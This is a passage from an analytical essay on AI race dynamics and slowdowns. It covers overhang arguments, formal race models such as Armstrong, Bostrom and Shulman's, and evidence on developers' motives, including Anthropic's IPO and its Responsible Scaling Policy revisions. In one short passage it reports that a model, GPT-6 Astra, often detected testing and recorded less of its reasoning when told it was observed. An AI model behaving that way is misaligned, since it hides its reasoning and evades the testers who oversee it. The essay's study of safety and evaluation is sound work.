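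I doubt chip production would slow much if developers only stopped building stronger models. As 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes, people could still use ChatGPT or Claude as they do today, and businesses could find new uses for them. All of this use would require chips, and developers could later use many of the same chips to train a new model.

Research into algorithms is harder to restrict than computing power because outsiders can't monitor it as easily, as Carlsmith (2026) explains in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. (He works at Anthropic but writes only for himself.) As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions can produce more capable AI. Some algorithmic improvements only help at large scale, so researchers would presumably find fewer of those if they couldn't train larger models. But if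 they can still use current models as research assistants, they may find the other improvements faster than they did in 2023.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, describes Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model as a six-week delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, while other research continues. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model predicts that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. If that is roughly right, developers would make up almost all of the six weeks. Nobody has observed this yet, but the projection suggests that stopping one input while leaving the others alone gains very little time.

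### Do slowdowns end suddenly?

If overhangs were common, there should be examples from other technologies. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress stopped for outside reasons and then quickly caught up to the earlier trend. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war and didn't properly resume until 1963, when drivers first broke the record in cars with jet engines, which engineers had meanwhile developed for aircraft. Two years of very fast progress followed, though not enough to return to the old trend. A later discussion of the findings raised the United States navy between the world wars as another partial match, but other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

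This makes a full return to the trend look unlikely, but it's weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Few technologies have stopped completely and then restarted completely, so the search could hardly have found many examples. Fast cars also attracted little money, whereas several of the richest companies in the world would be waiting to resume AI development.

The researcher also thinks that bans rarely end all at once. Governments find it easier to introduce rules than to repeal them, and the people who won a ban are usually still there to defend it. In 1974, the American National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules have remained tighter than before the halt.

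However, this applies better to laws than to promises. Companies that slow down voluntarily can change their minds in a day, and so can a government that fears its rivals are cheating. Stein-Perlman lists other ways a limit could end abruptly: it might expire, a court might strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough might cause a panic like the one after Sputnik. He suggests that governments plan how a limit will end before they impose it. They could raise the limit gradually, or replace it with safety tests for each large training run.

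Carlsmith similarly recommends restraints that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with developers able to move to the next level when they meet the safety standard for it. He thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress, followed by a race that resumes as before. Such a plan avoids the sudden end that the overhang argument assumes, as long as developers keep to it.

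The remaining premise, that a jump is worse than steady progress, seems right to me. Researchers learn more from a year with models close to the dangerous ones than from a year with much weaker models. But this is also a reason to slow down when dangerous models are close, which is what Amodei proposes. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a short halt in training that lets chips and research keep advancing, but not to a gradual slowdown of all three. It also doesn't support the claim that alignment requires more capable AI, because it is only about how evenly capabilities should rise.

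### How much time would be enough

Lifland, unlike Amodei, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe people are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system. The two are partly talking about different goals, because a year or two could greatly reduce the risk but still leave it large.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is also sceptical. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he describes Amodei's view as the theory that operational excellence and moderate caution will make the risk acceptable. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but says Amodei asserts without argument that the same will be true of much more powerful ones.

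Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that slowing to 50 isn't enough because the driver needs to stop. A slower car does need less distance to stop, though that helps only if the driver sees the edge in time. Whether moderate slowing is enough therefore depends partly on whether developers will be able to tell from tests that a model is about to become too dangerous.

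Extra time would also mean more deaths if safe superintelligence could save lives. Carlsmith estimates how much each year of delay would have to achieve to be worth it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. For example, a year of research that lowers the risk from 20% to 18% is worth the delay.

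This calculation depends on how fast the risk is falling, not how high it is. If research could not reduce a 50% risk, that risk would be no reason to wait for more research. Carlsmith expects the gains to exceed the threshold for at least a few years, because researchers would begin with the easier problems. But he warns that the danger from engineered diseases may grow in the meantime, as AI makes them easier to create.

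### What researchers could do with today's models

Extra time would probably help interpretability most. A commenter on Sotala's post compared AI research to engine design. The commenter said you learn very little from seeing a new engine run surprisingly well, and far more from opening it up and measuring the temperature, pressure and friction in every part. Sotala answered that nobody can put sensors in an engine before it exists. Both are right, which suggests building a capable model and then taking the time to examine it. According to an abstract of *The Urgency of Interpretability*, capabilities are advancing faster than interpretability research. If capabilities stayed where they are, researchers could catch up. Hardly any of the published work in this field has needed a frontier model.

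Extra time would also help theory, because much of it is serial work that adding researchers can't speed up. Theory depends least on new models, although Belrose's view of the years before GPT-3 suggests that theorists can waste a lot of time when they have nothing to test their ideas on.

Extra time would also help testers, who at present may have only just learned to test one model when its successor arrives. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Testers need better methods for models like this, and they can already practise on this one.

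Other research could stall, including the study of failures that appear only in stronger models. Researchers could partly test whether a method will carry over to the next model by developing it on older models, predicting its results on current ones, and checking the prediction. But the next increase in capability might still be different. Methods that rely on AI to help people judge difficult work may also have to wait for stronger models, as debate between models did when GPT-3 proved too weak for it.

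During a slowdown, automated alignment research would continue with existing models. As Carlsmith points out, time still matters when AI systems do most of the research, and a slowdown would give them more time. But if existing models can't produce the new concepts that alignment needs, running them for longer may not help, and people would have to supply those concepts.

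## How competition sets the pace: a formal model

Researchers could use extra time well, but a developer that gives it to them may lose to one that doesn't. Game theorists study what each player would do in situations like this, where its result also depends on the others' choices. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

Many models of AI competition build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In that model, teams race to build the first powerful AI and can get ahead by neglecting safety.

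### The 2013 model

The rules are simple:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which can be anything from 0 to μ with equal probability.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Precautions cost speed. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference.
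- A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e*, or enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, precautions almost entirely determine who wins.

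Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find the equilibrium, imagine that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

1. Its score rises by ε. This changes the result only if the team would otherwise have finished less than ε behind its best rival, which has probability ε/μ.
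2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*). If μ/(*ne*) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%.

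None of the teams wants this result. Suppose two teams begin with total safety, so that each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to about 0.82, it wins two-thirds of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.54. If both do this and keep responding to each other's last choice, their safety levels fall to 0.70, then 0.62, and eventually 0.5, where each team's expected payoff is only 0.25. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same game, expresses each team's average payoff as the average safety level multiplied by a number that depends only on *n* and *e*, so every team would gain if all of them were more careful.

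### Adding the difficulty of alignment

In the 2013 model, a given amount of safety always costs the same amount of speed. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds a factor *k* for the cost of safety (the alignment tax, in effect), so that a team's score becomes *c* − *ks*. Lowering safety by ε now raises the score by *k*ε, and the gain in step 2 becomes *k*ε*se*/μ. The loss is still ε/*n*, so the equilibrium is

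*s* = μ/(*nek*)

again with a maximum of 1. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams go from a safety level of 0.5 to total safety, and five teams go from 0.2 to 0.4. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ and *e* are both 1.

| | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |

Starting from five teams and *k* = 1, halving the sacrifice that safety requires lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, and reducing the number of teams to two lowers it by 30. Doing both lowers it by 80 points, compared with 50 if the two effects simply added. Competition and the difficulty of alignment multiply each other's effects in this model, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the risk. Even five teams that strongly mind losing to each other can be safe if precautions require little enough sacrifice, while two teams that hardly mind losing can be safe even when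 precautions require a lot.

Teams give up an amount of speed *ks* for safety. Until they reach total safety, this amount equals μ/(*ne*), so it depends on competition and not on the difficulty *k*, which only changes how much safety they get for the speed they give up. The formula assumes that each unit of safety requires giving up the same amount of speed, and a model in which the final units required more would give different numbers.

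The extension assumes that a team can always achieve alignment if it takes enough precautions. Under the necessity claim, no precautions can yet guarantee complete safety. To represent this, suppose that even total precautions succeed only 80% of the time. Winning is then worth 20% less, but so is each unit of safety. These effects cancel, so the danger that teams can't reduce doesn't make them any more careful. Two teams still choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of a good outcome falls from 50% to 40%.

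*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a race to AGI. A catastrophe would hurt every player no matter who moved first, so only the fear of coming second affects a player's choice between moving now and letting a rival go first. In both models, somebody will build the system whatever any one player does. If all the players could wait, a greater danger would give them more reason to do so.

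### What teams know about each other

One of the 2013 results surprised Armstrong and colleagues themselves. Teams that know more about capabilities can take more risks.

Suppose every team's capability is public and the best team leads the second by Δ. To overtake the leader, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ lower. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about *s* − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it *s*(1 − *e*). The second team does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety down to Δ/*e* to stay ahead. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%.

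If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams are more careful than weak ones, because they can afford to be. The paper's formulas give these risks for two teams:

| μ | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when enmity is high and ability matters a lot, but it can be safer when enmity is low. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team taking large risks is then less likely to win. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

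In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The largest developers are no longer in that position, because they can test each other's released models and compare the results with their own.

The danger of public knowledge depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this with a probability that depends on the size of the lead:

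P(first player wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

Here *d* is the first player's lead in performance, *e* is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At *m* = 0, each player has an even chance of winning. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model.

If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and even close rivals are careful. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, public knowledge helps because players who can see that they are far apart have no reason to gamble. Ignorance of one's own capability is still never riskier than private knowledge.

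The paper illustrates the private case with the race for intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Developers know that more computing power will give them a better model, which suggests a high *m*, but they often can't predict which abilities it will have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their work, that leading AI companies have published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to the 2013 prediction. They suggest that moderate uncertainty about progress explains this. They also warn against relying too much on any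 single model, including theirs.

### Cheaper safety and greater risk-taking

In the extension with *k*, teams use every reduction in the cost of safety to become safer. Real teams might instead use it to go faster, as a driver with better brakes might. Economists call this risk compensation.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* presents a model by Robert Trager and four colleagues in which competition can cancel out the entire benefit of an advance in AI safety. Suppose researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it. A company could keep the same performance and become safer, or it could build a more powerful and riskier system than it would have dared to build before. If its rivals build riskier systems, it may have to follow. Total risk can even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation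 considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

The effect is weaker when companies are already close to their maximum performance. They gain little from extra risk, so a safety improvement makes them safer. Oddly, a small breakthrough may therefore help most when companies are reckless, while companies that are already fairly careful may respond by taking more risks. A large enough breakthrough helps in both cases.

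*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, presents a related model of when states will use a dangerous technology before they have learned how to make it safe. Here too, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of safety improvements if states aren't yet using the riskiest versions. In this model, a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. A state that is far behind, or that doesn't much mind losing, waits unless it catches up. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind is willing to gamble, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety. The shared risk therefore falls if that state catches up with the leader.

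Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers. *Notes on risk compensation*, which explains the theory with AI as its main example, takes no position on how large the effect should be in that case. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) modelled the price of computing power and found that subsidising the more safety-conscious developer doesn't reliably make the race safer if its competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

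### Racing over many rounds

Teams in the 2013 model choose once, whereas Han and colleagues study races in which players choose repeatedly and successful strategies spread through copying. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two players share the income from the AI market each round in proportion to their speed. Players who choose safety pay for it and move more slowly than those who don't.

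Suppose the market is worth 12 per round, safety costs 1, and unsafe players are twice as fast. Two safe players get 5 each. If one becomes unsafe, it gets 8 and the other gets 3. If both are unsafe, they get 6 each. Within a single round, a player does better by being unsafe whatever the other does, so any incentive to be safe has to come from later rounds or from outside the game. Han and colleagues examine penalties for unsafe players and rewards for safe ones.

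In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played such a race, repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development without knowing when it would end. Their choices depended on how they had begun, what their opponent did, and whether they feared falling behind, as well as on their general appetite for risk. This is some evidence for the incentive claim, since the same person may be careful or reckless depending on the rival.

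*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of a two-player race designed by Domingos and Han, extends it to more companies, and tests it on language models. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds. The more often a player has chosen unsafe development, the more likely it is to lose everything at the end. But each player risks only its own winnings. In a race to build dangerous AI, a player would also be risking everyone else's future, and would presumably have even less reason to hold back.

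### How fast developers go

The models discussed so far describe how careful players are but explain little about the pace of AI development. In the 2013 model, the teams' scores determine which team finishes first but not when, and no team can stop. In models from 2026, developers can slow down.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

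Suppose both companies' profits grow by 4% a year when they race at full speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as capabilities can. If both slow down to keep pace with safety, their profits grow by only 2% a year. If racing brings a constant 2% yearly chance of disaster, the two choices are equally good, and at any higher risk both companies earn more by pacing. Each might still be tempted to race ahead while the other is slow. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when the danger is low enough. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing is not.

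Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, so the difficulty of alignment also affects the race in this way. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new model for some time can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest because the teams in their model could use knowledge only to decide how many corners to cut. If companies can see a rival speed up and react to it, knowledge also discourages cheating.

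However, a company may race even if it expects to lose by it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that this happens once there are more than a certain number of companies. For example, suppose two companies could build AGI, and that it has a 50% chance of bringing its developer a gain of 10 and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company 20. A company that builds it alone can expect to lose 5, so it would prefer that nobody build it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, the company can expect to lose 10 if it stays out, and only 7.5 if it joins and has an even chance of winning. As Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, companies are affected by a catastrophe "whether they're in the market or not". This could explain why the head of a company might sincerely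 warn about AI and still build it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of how much competition speeds up AI development. In its model, three companies decide how much of their computing power to spend on capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, compared with 69 months and 4.1% under a common rule that serves their joint interests.

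Gan attributes the difference in risk to two factors. Each company wants the prize for arriving first, and each counts only its own share of the danger it causes. Removing the prize before the second factor eliminates over 90% of the difference. Removing it afterward eliminates less, and the average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the two factors multiply, as competition and difficulty do in the extension of the 2013 model.

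Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would go that fast. The figures therefore don't show that competition sets the pace, but the model can show how strong the contest must be if they are right. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.083. Without a contest, an impatient company that counted all of the danger would accept a month's delay if it lowered the hazard by at least 0.0025. Each company counts only a third of the danger, so it would require 0.0075. The reduction at the racing pace is much larger than that, so something other than impatience must be making the companies hurry, and in the model that can only be the contest.

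This argument fails if the danger at full speed is below about 11.8%. A month's delay then saves so little that three impatient companies would go at least as fast without any prize for being first. We can therefore infer from a developer's speed that competition drives it only if we assume the developer thinks the danger is fairly large.

The model also assumes that researchers learn about safety at a constant rate, however capable their AI systems are. A year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety advances at a fixed rate during a pause. Both models therefore assume that the necessity claim is false. If safety research stalled without more capable AI, a slower pace could increase the total danger in Gan's model, because people would spend longer with risky systems.

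In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

### What the models leave out

The most obvious omission from the 2013 model was repeated play. Companies that compete repeatedly can punish a rival for speeding up or reward it for holding back. Companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do this, but those in Gan's model each choose one research share and keep it throughout.

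Most race models also leave out government or add it only afterwards. The right rule depends on what players compete over. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because companies still gain as much from speed, although audits may make their work safer. Even requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety would lower the racing risk only from 75% to 53.6%.

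Liability would change the 2013 result. Suppose only the team that causes a disaster has to pay a penalty. With two teams and μ = *e* = 1, a penalty worth half the prize would raise the safety level from 0.5 to 0.83, and a penalty equal to the prize would raise it to 1. But courts can collect the penalty only if both they and a solvent company survive the disaster. Liability could therefore make developers more careful about risks such as a large cyberattack but do little about the worst outcomes, unless developers had to pay for insurance in advance.

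Customers who pay for safety lower *k* and may even make it negative, as when training with human feedback made GPT-3 more useful. Gan leaves customers out of the companies' payoffs to isolate the incentive for speed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) studies the incentives that race models omit, in supply chains where some companies build models and others use them in products. An earlier supply-chain model found that weak safety regulation could backfire, but this one does not find this. A single *k* also doesn't distinguish the safety that customers notice from the safety they don't notice, which racing companies would probably cut first.

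In the 2013 model, the teams also agree about the danger and judge it correctly. If two teams with μ = *e* = 1 both underestimated the danger by 20%, they would choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the true risk would rise from 50% to 75%. Real developers also disagree about the danger, and the least worried may be the most likely to win. *Notes on risk compensation* argues that disagreement about how much additional safety work reduces the danger matters more for risk compensation than disagreement about its overall size. A developer that doubts such work helps has little reason to do it, even without rivals.

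## What drives AI developers in practice

The formal models show how competition could set the pace of AI development, but not whether it does. One way to find out is to compare what developers do with what each explanation predicts.

If developers built stronger models mainly for alignment research, they would do so when their researchers had questions that existing models couldn't answer. Once their models were capable enough for the open safety questions, they would stop building stronger ones and move staff and computing power to answering those questions. They would have little reason to respond to rivals' releases. If competition were the main motive, developers would respond to those releases, spend heavily to keep up, and weaken safety commitments that made them fall behind. Developers might also build mainly because they expect large benefits. In that case, they would keep building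 regardless of what their rivals did, and their caution would depend on how dangerous they thought AI was.

Some evidence fits all of these explanations. Large models are expensive, so even a developer that wanted them only for study would need a lot of revenue. A developer that thinks safety research must happen at the frontier would also try to keep up with its rivals. The most informative cases are therefore those where keeping up and answering safety questions require different actions.

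### Revenue and computing bills

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up 1,300%. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) put third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, more than in the previous six months combined.

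OpenAI has not gone public yet. It told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to an unnamed source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

AI developers' income depends on new models. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's draft prospectus, new models drive customer usage, and therefore revenue. The prospectus also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to users' dislike of several of its models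 and partly to the strength of Astra. Revenue still rose by almost half that quarter, which Mowshowitz did not consider good growth.

Anthropic has also committed to buying computing power years ahead. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) gives a total of $475 billion over the next decade, most of which the company can't cancel, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity in their agreement is available, which Anthropic expects in December. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the roughly $5 billion Anthropic spent on all its infrastructure and computing in the third quarter. To pay such bills, Anthropic has to sell much more,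 which it says requires new models.

These bills make a slowdown expensive, but Anthropic still has some freedom to choose one. At the end of June it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz also explains that a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so new shareholders can't force them to go faster. But the founders have a financial interest of their own, since together they own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

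In September, the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. But a month later, according to The Paypers, the company was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing.

How a developer divides its computing power reveals more about its priorities than how much it buys. Wang and Soni report that, according to Anthropic, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. That figure covers only one week and relies on Anthropic's own definition of safety work, and some safety work needs researchers more than computing power.

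Alignment research's share could reasonably be low while a model is in training, because building something to study often costs far more than studying it, as with a particle accelerator. But if alignment research determined the pace of development, its share should rise sharply once the model was finished. A company that releases models in a continuous, overlapping series never reaches that point.

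### AI-written code and AI-led research

Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to build Claude. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production software. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work, up from under 1% in February 2026. These figures are hard to interpret because a share of code measures volume rather than difficulty, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of that work Claude led.

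AI systems can do alignment research as well as capability research, so automating research doesn't by itself establish a developer's motive. But Anthropic gave investors a competitive reason for it. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

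According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place. A developer that built models for its alignment researchers would have no reason to build them faster than it could evaluate them. However, companies list many unlikely risks in a prospectus, so this warning doesn't mean Anthropic plans to move that fast.

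In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it found Anthropic's leaders sincere. A market leader's call for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of its motives, because either concern about safety or a wish to protect its lead would lead it to make one.

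### Responding to rivals' releases

In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reported that the company paused work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT. The competition explanation predicts this response. Google's release didn't raise a new alignment question that OpenAI needed a better ChatGPT to answer. But in his memo, Altman asked for a faster, more reliable and more personalised product, which isn't the same as a more capable frontier model.

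Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus ten days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The timing is only weak evidence of inconsistency, because the company must have started work on the model long before and the essay mainly proposed that developers slow down together.

Anthropic has also sometimes given up part of a lead. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed signs that Anthropic was racing. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only selected partners could use them, for defence. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed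 involved sacrifices, but suspects that in several cases other considerations left Anthropic little choice.

The Mythos delay is evidence that safety affects when Anthropic sells a model. It is weaker evidence that safety affects how fast Anthropic develops models, since a company can withhold one model from customers while working on the next.

### The February 2026 policy revision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a more direct test, because it contained a promise that could force the company to stop. Under the policy, which dates from September 2023, Anthropic would test its models for dangerous abilities and hold back any that were too risky until it had sufficient safeguards, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains. Before 2026, the policy required Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless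 of what other developers did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for AI that could double the speed of AI progress:

- The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that such a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and that neither outside attackers nor the developer's own staff could use it to cause one.
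- Anthropic's own plan is to keep records of all critical development work and use AI to check them, assess its models' alignment, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that outsiders review.

Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan in any case, but does not guarantee that the plan will make such a model safe enough. It has made separate commitments aimed at meeting the stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

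The policy attributes this change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, likewise said that unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

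A developer is unlikely to publish a much more direct statement of the incentive claim than this. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". It gave up the commitment because it expected pressure from less careful rivals, before that pressure had forced it to choose.

The old policy was becoming harder to satisfy. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a misaligned model and explain how it had reduced them.

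Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had become dangerous, or which safeguards would be enough. Without a defined standard, its commitment would have been hard to keep even if it had no competitors. Amodei later defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic had faced a similar problem before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including tests for early warning signs, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without those tests, and told Obsolete that a 2024 revision had made the promise outdated.

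Some of Anthropic's commitments still apply whatever its rivals do. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, mentions filters, access controls and security measures for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.1 of the policy, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, did not restore the earlier commitment to pause. Being free to pause is much weaker than having promised to, since any company can choose to stop its own work.

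### A research plan for too little time

Competition also influences which alignment research people do. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), an Anthropic researcher proposed a strategy for early AGI systems, named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Ideally, developers would understand alignment well enough to know whether their training had worked. The researcher thought that reaching that understanding could easily take many years, and that developers couldn't count on having that long because of a lack of regulation, competition in the industry, and the large potential benefits of powerful AI, including for safety research.

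Developers plan to train a model with existing methods and then examine it in many ways, for example by studying its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. When they no longer find any, they release the model and continue to monitor it.

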